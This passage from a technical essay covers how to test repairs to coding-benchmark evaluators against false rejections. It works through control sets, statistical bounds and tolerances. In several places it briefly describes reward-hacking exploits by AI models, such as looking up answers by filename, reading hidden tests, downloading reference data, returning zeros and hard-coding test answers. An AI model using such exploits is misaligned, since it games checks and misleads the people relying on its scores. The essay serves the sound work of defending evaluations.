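| Loop without the fresh solve | 91.5% | 98.0% | 73.2% |
| Loop without patch review | 93.5% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
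| Loop with no checks | 71.2% | 73.5% | 57.5% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 88.2% | 72.5% |

The benign solve rate fell by less than two percentage points from the original with all three checks, and by 22 without them. Across 306 attack attempts and 306 benign attempts, dropping the checks blocked 17 more attacks but reduced the number of benign passes by 61.

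The losses without checks were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Opus 5 never passed 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 when the checks were in place. About 97% of its honest attempts at the other 75 passed, so the unchecked patches seem to have made some tasks impossible while leaving most others unharmed. Systematic errors would produce this pattern. The benign solve rate had already fallen to 74.8% after two rounds.

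The broken tasks may also make the 57.5% attack success rate misleadingly low. As on KernelBench, an evaluator that blocks honest work tends to block attacks too. If no attack succeeded on the 27 broken tasks, the success rate on the other 75 was 78%, well above the 64% that the same calculation gives for the loop with all its checks. The published averages don't show which tasks the successful attacks came from, so the true rate on those 75 could be lower.

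The results for individual checks are less clear. The benign solve rate was 3.6 points lower without replay, but slightly higher without the fresh solve or without patch review. Even the drop without replay could be chance. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 8.5 points to a gain of about 1.

The checks overlap, which would explain why removing one has so little effect. A patch that breaks the usual way of solving a task will probably fail both replay and the fresh solve, so either check can stop it. Patch review mostly guards against patches that weaken the evaluator, so there was less reason to expect it to protect honest passes.

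Removing the fresh solve coincided with a higher attack success rate, 73.2% instead of 63.1%. This is odd, because removing a check lets more patches through, which should make attacks harder. The feedback from failed solves may have helped the fixer write better patches, or the loop may have found a different series of exploits. Removing the fresh solve also lowered the estimated cost for the whole set of tasks from about $153 to $84, although both figures exclude some model calls.

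The two rows for a single repair come from a simpler procedure. The attacker collected up to 15 successful exploits against the unchanged evaluator, and the fixer then wrote one repair to block them all. Compared with separate grading alone, the repair lowered the honest pass rate by 11.4 points without checks and by less than one point with them. However, repairs made with checks stopped fewer attacks, perhaps because some failed the checks and left the evaluator unchanged.

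Results for other models and benchmarks are more mixed. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The table shows benign solve rates before and after the full procedure, including separate grading.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | 90.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 91.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 95.6% → 96.9% | 98.7% → 98.1% | 92.5% → 90.6% |
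| SETA, 155 tasks | 94.2% → 90.3% | 95.3% → 90.3% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

On KernelBench, where the earlier loop had ended up rejecting every honest kernel, no model lost more than two points. On SETA, all three models lost between 4 and 8 points despite the checks. Gemini lost twice as much as Sol, and if the attempts are independent, Gemini's loss is too large to be due to chance. Some of these failures may be honest mistakes that a better test now catches, but the result suggests that a patch can pass all three checks and still do harm.

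### The file that eleven solutions did not need

In one Terminal-Bench task, the model has to write a command-line program that classifies images. An attacker found that it could look up the answers by filename, so the fixer added checks on the content of the images. The fixer also let only the expected outputs reach the grading container, instead of the whole application directory.

All 11 stored solutions passed when replayed with the patch. In a blind solve, a fresh solver then wrote a small launcher that called a second file, `cli_tool.py`. The new list didn't include that file, so the launcher arrived without it and failed. The patch was stopped because of this failure.

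The fixer learned which file was missing, added it to the list and kept the checks on image content. All 11 stored solutions and a fresh attempt then passed. The patch could block the exploit without rejecting the launcher because the exploit didn't involve the second file.

The 11 successes showed only that none of those solutions depended on a file outside the new list. Even with the corrected patch, a valid program whose helper is named `classifier.py` will still fail if the list names `cli_tool.py` and no other helper file. A more general repair would transfer every source file the model wrote but prevent those files from replacing anything the evaluator uses.

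### Controls favour what already passes

A control set can only include solutions to tasks that somebody has solved. Zeng and colleagues kept a task only if Luna could still solve it after the move to separate grading, with the reference solution available as a hint. On SETA, this requirement and two tests of the reference solution reduced the number of tasks from 241 to 155. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks too hard for Luna, where valid solutions are rarer and a false rejection is harder to notice.

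Drawing controls from accepted work causes a second bias, because it leaves out every valid solution that the old evaluator wrongly rejected. Suppose there are 100 valid solutions and the old evaluator rejects 20 of them. The owner builds a control set from the other 80, and the new evaluator rejects 4 of those. This gives a false rejection rate of 5%, which is correct for the solutions the old evaluator accepted. But if the new evaluator still rejects the original 20, the true rate across all 100 is 24%.

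The inherited part can be very large. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 19 agents passed each task before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0. On a task about outlining cells in images, no attempts passed under the old version and 53.3% passed under the new one, which had revised instructions and tests. An owner who collected accepted solutions under the old version would have had no controls for that task. On another task, the old tests accepted 5% of attempts and the repaired ones accepted 80%. The few solutions accepted at first happened to satisfy an unfair test, so they would probably have kept passing even if that test had become stricter.

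A control set that was adequate for older models can also miss a valid approach that only newer models take. The stored solutions in Zeng and colleagues came mainly from weaker models, but the repairs are meant for grading stronger ones, which may solve tasks in other ways. Buchanan and colleagues give this as one reason benchmarks need continuing maintenance.

Owners can correct part of this bias by looking beyond accepted submissions. They can have people review a sample of rejected submissions and add the valid ones to the set. They can also ask an engineer to solve the task from the instructions alone, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* did to test its revised instructions. Both methods take more work than storing past passes, but they can find valid solutions that the old evaluator would reject.

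### When a strict and a lenient evaluator disagree

A submission that passes the old evaluator and fails the new one may be an exploit or a valid solution that the new evaluator wrongly rejects. Labeling every such submission an exploit hides any false rejections the new evaluator adds, because each one then counts as evidence of cheating.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, use a more careful rule. They trained coding models with a lenient evaluator that runs submitted code inside an ordinary test framework, where the code can interfere with the result. To audit the models, they used a strict evaluator that calls the submitted function directly in a separate process and compares its output with the expected text. They label a submission s as a confirmed hack only if three conditions hold:

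$$\text{hack}(s) = 1 \iff D(s) \neq \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; E_{\text{lenient}}(s) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

Here D(s) is the set of known cheating mechanisms that a program finds in the submission's code, and 1 means that an evaluator accepts the submission. Finding a mechanism isn't enough, because the suspicious code may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. A disagreement between the evaluators isn't enough either, because the strict one may reject a submission for an unrelated reason, such as number formatting.

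Suppose the lenient evaluator accepts 600 valid solutions and 40 exploits, and the strict one rejects all the exploits and 5% of the valid solutions. The two then disagree on 70 submissions, 30 of them valid, so labeling every disagreement an exploit would be wrong 43% of the time. If the full rule also requires the program to find a suspicious mechanism, and the program finds one in only 2% of those 30 valid solutions, the rule would mislabel fewer than one of them on average.

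The rule can still miss exploits and mislabel valid solutions. It looks for only three mechanisms, so it misses any other exploit. Hu and colleagues found that their Qwen models passed the strict evaluator mainly by hard-coding answers to the test cases, so a submission that passes both evaluators isn't necessarily a valid control. A valid solution also gets the label if it contains harmless code that resembles one of the mechanisms and the strict evaluator wrongly rejects it.

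An owner testing a tightened evaluator can usefully read the submissions on which the old and new tests disagree. Those that show a known exploit mechanism are probably exploits. The others may include new kinds of exploits, honest mistakes that the old tests missed, and valid solutions that the new tests wrongly reject, so someone has to read them to tell them apart.

### How maintainers check repairs

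An audit can find some bad requirements before anyone runs a control. Tu and colleagues have a model compare a task's instructions, reference, evaluator and environment and report contradictions. In one drug-discovery task, the instructions require molecules in a standard chemical notation, but the evaluator checks for the name of a drug, so a correctly formatted answer would fail. Five models together audited 50 tasks for less than $15.

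The reports still need expert review. On ScienceAgentBench tasks with confirmed defects, only 41% to 58% of the defects each model reported from the task files fully or partly matched a known one, although some of the others may also have been real. Experts can also add unnecessary requirements. One group revised a biology question to require a decimal proportion instead of a percentage, even though the model judge already accepted both. If the owner later replaced the judge with exact matching, correct percentages would be rejected because of the new wording.

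Buchanan and colleagues used a similar audit to produce Terminal-Bench 2.1, which revises 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Models gathered evidence from past attempts and public complaints, then proposed repairs. A separate command rebuilt the task and ran the reference solution. Models couldn't apply changes themselves, so a maintainer reviewed every proposed change. This review mattered because the published precision and recall imply that the audit flagged about 35 tasks, of which maintainers revised only 20. The audit hadn't flagged the other 8 revised tasks.

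When a test demands something that the instructions don't mention, maintainers can change either the test or the instructions. An earlier revision of the benchmark, by the developer Z.ai, added the demand to the instructions, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* did for its tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, on the grounds that spelling out what the test expects gives away part of the answer. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, likewise recommends that tests for new tasks check the outcome and not the approach.

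Sometimes the extra requirement is worth keeping. In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical. The maintainers kept this rule and stated it in the instructions.

The effect of the repairs on pass rates is hard to interpret for many tasks because the maintainers changed more than one part of the task at once, such as the instructions and the tests. For five tasks, however, they changed only the tests:

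| Task | Pass rate in version 2.0 | Pass rate in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One file that runs as both C and Python | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| One file that runs as both Rust and C | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| Serving a language model | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Statistical sampling with Stan | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Training a text classifier | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The first two changes are far too large to be due to chance, and Buchanan and colleagues attribute them to valid solutions that the old tests had rejected. The three small drops could come from slightly stricter tests or from variation between runs, since each version graded new attempts.

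A lower pass rate can also reflect a better evaluator. On a document-formatting task, the rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old evaluator had given credit to wrong outputs. A broken setup had left it without the correct answer to compare them against. Looser tests, however, could have let exploits through. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, seven models together passed 559 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, and the judges found cheating on 22 of them (4%). This suggests that most passes on the new version are genuine, though the figure doesn't separate the revised tasks from the rest.

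Luo and colleagues check repairs by replaying the recorded exploit, confirming that the reference solution still gets full credit, and then running new attempts and auditing any that pass. Stored exploits have the same limitation as stored solutions, as one of their three case studies shows. An agent had read a protected fix from a software project's history. The first repair removed that history, which blocked the recorded exploit, but one of seven new attempts read a copy of a hidden test that was still in the environment. After they removed the copy, none of the later attempts reached the protected material, and one solved the task honestly.

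Another case shows that a successful repair may reveal little about false rejections. In a task that required reconstructing a robot's structure, three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot. The researchers blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and the audit judged it legitimate. That pass shows that the task is still solvable, but not whether the block also stops some valid solutions, such as one that needs to download a software library.

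When a repair blocks the exploit and no legitimate attempt passes afterwards, Luo and colleagues label the task "structurally sealed but not yet validated". They don't treat it as ready for reuse, because without a known valid solution they can't tell a hard task from an impossible one.

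## Error tolerances declared in advance

Running a patched evaluator on a control set shows how many valid solutions it rejects. The owner then has to decide whether that number is low enough. An error tolerance is the largest error rate the owner will allow, and it works best when set before the test.

### Why the limit comes first

An owner who has spent a week blocking an exploit wants the patch to pass. If the patch rejects 4 of 60 valid controls, the owner can easily excuse each rejection. One solution uses an odd library, another runs slowly, and a third perhaps never belonged in the set. These reasons may be good, but the owner looked for them only because the patch had failed.

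On SETA, honest passes fell by 4 to 8 percentage points after the repairs by Zeng and colleagues. Readers may disagree about whether fewer successful attacks justify that drop, and they can't settle the disagreement from the numbers alone unless a limit was set beforehand.

The right limit on false rejections depends on how people will use the scores. If two leading models differ by 2 points, an evaluator that may reject 5% of one model's valid work can't rank them. Tasks with many steps need a stricter limit at each step. To keep false rejections below 5% over a task of eight independent steps, the rate per step has to stay below 1 − 0.95^(1/8), about 0.64%.

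None of the studies discussed so far set a limit on false rejections, with a confidence level, before testing a patch. A brief search found no benchmark or training report that does either. The closest is the replay rule of Zeng and colleagues, which allows no rejections among the stored solutions but sets no minimum number of them.

### What zero rejections show

Suppose an evaluator rejects a share p of all valid solutions. It accepts n independent controls with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

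$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Valid controls, all accepted | 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 23.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 controls, 3/n is a good approximation. The first row corresponds to the common practice of checking a new test only on the reference solution. The second matches the image-classification task, where a patch passed all 11 replays and then rejected a valid program. Eleven successes were too few to rule out a false rejection rate of 20%.

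The same reasoning applies to exploits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests evaluators on automatically generated answers, cautions that a false acceptance rate of zero on those answers does not mean the rate is zero for all possible submissions.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of three model judges that reviews research code for cheating. The panel flagged none of 102 honest submissions, so if the submissions were independent, its false flag rate is below 2.9% with 95% confidence. The paper gives an upper bound of 3.6% because it uses a two-sided interval and a different method. At 2.9%, the panel would falsely flag about 28 of 960 valid submissions.

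The 102 controls were 32 reference solutions and 70 submissions that a separate evaluator had labelled free of cheating. This set probably contains little honest work that looks suspicious, so the bound applies mainly to ordinary solutions.

### Controls that are not independent

Two solutions to the same task face the same tests, so a test that wrongly rejects one is likely to reject the other. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If the n controls come in groups of m with correlation ρ, they are worth roughly

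$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, eight responses to one problem count as 1.7. If 102 controls came in groups of three with the same correlation, they would count as about 50, and the bound would rise from 2.9% to 5.9%.

Solutions from one model aren't independent either. On KernelBench, the relaxed final evaluator of Zhong and colleagues accepted 98% of Gemini's 49 honest kernels, as did the original evaluator. Even if both accepted the same 48 kernels, the added false rejection rate could be as high as 6%, and that bound applies only to the ways Gemini tends to multiply matrices.

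The formula doesn't hold at all if whoever wrote a patch could run the controls while writing it, as the fixers in Zeng and colleagues' paper could with some of their controls.

### What an average can hide

A patch that rejects every solution using a particular library still meets a 5% limit on false rejections if only 3% of valid solutions use that library. The owner may not notice, because a random set of 59 controls has a 17% chance of containing no solution that uses the library.

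In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an evaluator rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A control set drawn mostly from easy problems would make its false rejection rate look close to zero. The KernelBench evaluator that accepted 94% of Gemini's honest kernels and 22% of Opus's averaged 58%, which is far from its rate for either model.

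The owner should therefore list the types of solution that matter and set a requirement for each. One control per type is enough to detect a complete ban on that type. To show that the false rejection rate within a type is below 10%, the owner needs 29 controls of that type, all accepted.

### A complete acceptance rule

Here is a possible rule for a coding benchmark whose owner will accept up to 5% added false rejections and up to 10% of exploits getting through.

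| Part of the rule | What the owner writes down before the test |
|---|---|
| Valid controls | 181 solutions that the old evaluator accepts, each from a different task, from several models and people, and hidden from the patch's author |
| Exploit controls | 29 working exploits from different tasks, also hidden |
| Limit on added false rejections | 5%: the patch fails if it rejects more than 4 valid controls |
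| Limit on accepted exploits | 10%: the patch fails if it accepts any exploit control |
| Solution types | The patch fails if it rejects every control of a listed type |
| Confidence level | 95% for each limit |
| Disputed controls | Two reviewers settle whether a control is valid before anyone runs the patch, and no control leaves the set afterwards |
| On failure | The old evaluator stays in place, or the owner withdraws the affected tasks, and the next patch faces new controls |

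Because the valid controls all passed the old evaluator, this rule limits only the strictness the patch adds. A patch must meet both limits, so the two confidence levels need no correction for multiple testing. A patch that exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

A rule with 59 valid controls and no rejections allowed would give the same protection with a third of the controls, but it would also turn away many good patches:

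| Valid controls | Rejections allowed | Chance that a patch passes if it rejects 5% of valid solutions | Chance that a patch passes if it rejects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

An owner with only 59 controls would discard nearly half of the patches that do just 1% damage, and would be tempted to make exceptions to the rule.

Testing more patches raises the chance of accepting one that rejects too many valid solutions. If an owner tests ten patches that each reject 5% of valid solutions, at least one passes about 40% of the time, even with new controls for every patch. To keep this overall risk at 5%, the owner can fix the number of attempts beforehand and make each test stricter. With ten attempts and no rejections allowed, each test needs 104 controls instead of 59.

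The rule also needs an expiry date. Gupta and Joshi describe an evaluator that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, so someone has to check a sample of answers independently.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same controls

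Suppose an old evaluator rejects 10 of 200 valid controls and a new one rejects 18 of the same 200. Chance could easily explain that difference if each had graded a separate set (p = 0.12), but with a shared set only the changed verdicts matter. Say the new evaluator rejects nine controls that the old one accepted and accepts one that the old one rejected.

If the two evaluators had equal false rejection rates, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way. With b solutions lost and c gained, where c is the smaller number, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

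$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

For nine and one, this is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or 2.1%. The paired comparison therefore gives fairly strong evidence of harm, which the totals alone would not show.

The acceptance rule requires evidence that the loss is below the limit, and a large p-value doesn't provide it. Three lost solutions and none gained give p = 0.25, but a small control set would give that result even for a damaging patch. In the example, the new evaluator rejects 9 of the 190 controls the old one accepted. That is 4.7%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%, so the patch fails a 5% limit.

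Zhong and colleagues could rescore stored kernels because the models that wrote them had no access to the evaluator or its verdicts, so a new evaluator wouldn't have changed what they wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model adapts to the verdicts. Rescoring old submissions then shows which of them a patched evaluator rejects, but not what the model will learn to write when trained with it.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

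An owner who knows both error rates can estimate how many submissions are really valid. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that was developed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The passes consist of valid solutions that the evaluator accepts and invalid ones that it fails to reject:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-\text{true})\times\text{FAR}$$

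Here FRR is the false rejection rate and FAR is the false acceptance rate. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FAR}}{1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}}$$

In the worked example at the start, the new evaluator had a pass rate of 54.5%, a false acceptance rate of 1.25% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The formula estimates the share of valid submissions as 0.5325/0.8875 = 60%, which is correct, since 600 of the 1,000 submissions were valid. The old evaluator's figures (67.8%, 22.5% and 2%) also give 60%. The pass rate fell by 13 percentage points although the submissions were the same.

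The uncorrected pass rate is accurate only when the true pass rate equals FAR/(FAR + FRR), where FAR is the false acceptance rate and FRR is the false rejection rate. It is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when the true rate is above it. Tightening the evaluator lowered that value from 92% to 11%, so the benchmark went from overstating almost every model's pass rate to understating it.

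The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are estimates. Suppose they come from a test in which the evaluator rejected 10 of 100 valid controls and accepted one of 80 invalid ones. The usual large-sample formula then gives an interval of about 55% to 65% for the true rate. An interval that ignored the evaluator's errors would run from 51% to 58% and miss the true value.

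Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the valid controls, so the owner should collect more of those. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten controls of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

### When the correction fails

Like the backward correction for training rewards, the formula requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 and becomes unstable as their sum approaches 1. It can also give impossible results, such as a negative corrected pass rate when the observed rate is 1% and the false acceptance rate is 1.25%.

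A more common problem is that one pair of error rates doesn't fit every model. At iteration 11 on KernelBench, the evaluator rejected about 4% of Gemini's honest kernels that had originally passed. Using that rate to correct Opus's 22% acceptance rate would raise it only to 23%, although the original evaluator accepted 90% of the same Opus kernels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a comparison worse. A model judge graded two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

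| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's J (1 minus the sum of its two error rates) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

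PPI++ bases its estimate for each model on human-labelled answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead. In maths, the difference between the two J values was small enough to be chance, and the shared correction still produced a confident error. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J between models as warning signs and not as proof that a correction is safe.

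Even a perfect correction fixes only the total, because it doesn't identify which rejected solutions were valid. An agent that solved a task in a banned way still has a failure on its record.

### Tolerances for numerical answers

Owners also have to decide how far a valid numerical answer may differ from the reference. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Fast kernels split a long sum among many processors and add the parts in a different order from the reference, so two correct programs rarely agree in every digit.

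KernelBench compares outputs with the PyTorch function `torch.allclose`. It accepts an output x for a reference y if every number in the output satisfies

$$|x - y| \le \alpha + \beta\,|y|$$

The relative tolerance β allows larger errors in larger numbers. On its own it would reject almost any rounding error when y is zero, so the absolute tolerance α adds a fixed allowance. (The maths checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 used only a relative tolerance.)

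Because every number in the output has to pass, a slightly narrower tolerance can reject nearly all valid work. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million numbers. Suppose a valid kernel's rounding errors are independent and normally distributed. The kernel then fails about 3% of the time with a tolerance of six standard deviations and more than 99.9% of the time with a tolerance of five. Real rounding errors don't follow this model exactly, but an owner should still test even a small change on valid kernels.

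Narrow tolerances also rule out whole methods. TF32, a reduced-precision format on NVIDIA processors, keeps only about three decimal digits but makes matrix multiplication much faster. A TF32 kernel would usually pass at a relative tolerance of 1% but would fail at 0.001%. The task should therefore state how much precision it requires.

Owners sometimes have a good reason to narrow a tolerance. Zhong and colleagues list an exploit in which a program returns zeros, without computing anything, for a task whose correct outputs are all close to zero. A smaller α would block this but could also reject valid programs for their rounding errors. Where the task allows it, testing on inputs that produce larger outputs blocks the exploit without changing the tolerance.

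The patch review of Zeng and colleagues blocks tolerances narrower than the benchmark's own. This in effect declares the limit in advance, so a fixer can't decide after finding an exploit that valid answers should have been more precise. Fixers who reuse a repair from another task must also keep each task's own tolerance, because a limit that suits one operation may be too strict for another. The rule doesn't help if the benchmark's original tolerance was too narrow.

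### Speed thresholds

Speed measurements vary from run to run, so they need a tolerance as well. In their final KernelBench tests, Zeng and colleagues accept an honest kernel if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the reference speed. Suppose a kernel is exactly as fast as the reference and the measured ratio varies with a standard deviation of 3%. A 100% threshold would reject it half the time, and a 95% threshold about 5% of the time.

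Zhong and colleagues required only 50% of the reference speed, so the benign solve rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable. A correct kernel at 70% of the reference speed would pass their threshold but fail the other paper's. Zeng and colleagues also used the 50% threshold inside their repair loop. A patch that slowed legitimate kernels from 100% to 60% of the reference speed could have passed the loop's fresh solve but still lowered the final benign solve rate.

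Zhong and colleagues' repair loop treated a reported speedup of at least 10 times as a successful attack. They raised the threshold to 12 times for their final tests to avoid counting a few TF32 kernels with speedups between 10 and 12 times, which they describe as lossy but arguably legitimate.

Sparing those kernels is reasonable, but the explanation suggests that the threshold was chosen after the results were known. Raising it can only lower the reported attack success rate, and it also excludes any real exploit that falls between 10 and 12. Zeng and colleagues kept the threshold at 10 and had a model judge confirm that each fast kernel was an exploit. This lets a legitimate TF32 kernel through at any speed, provided the judge recognises it as legitimate.
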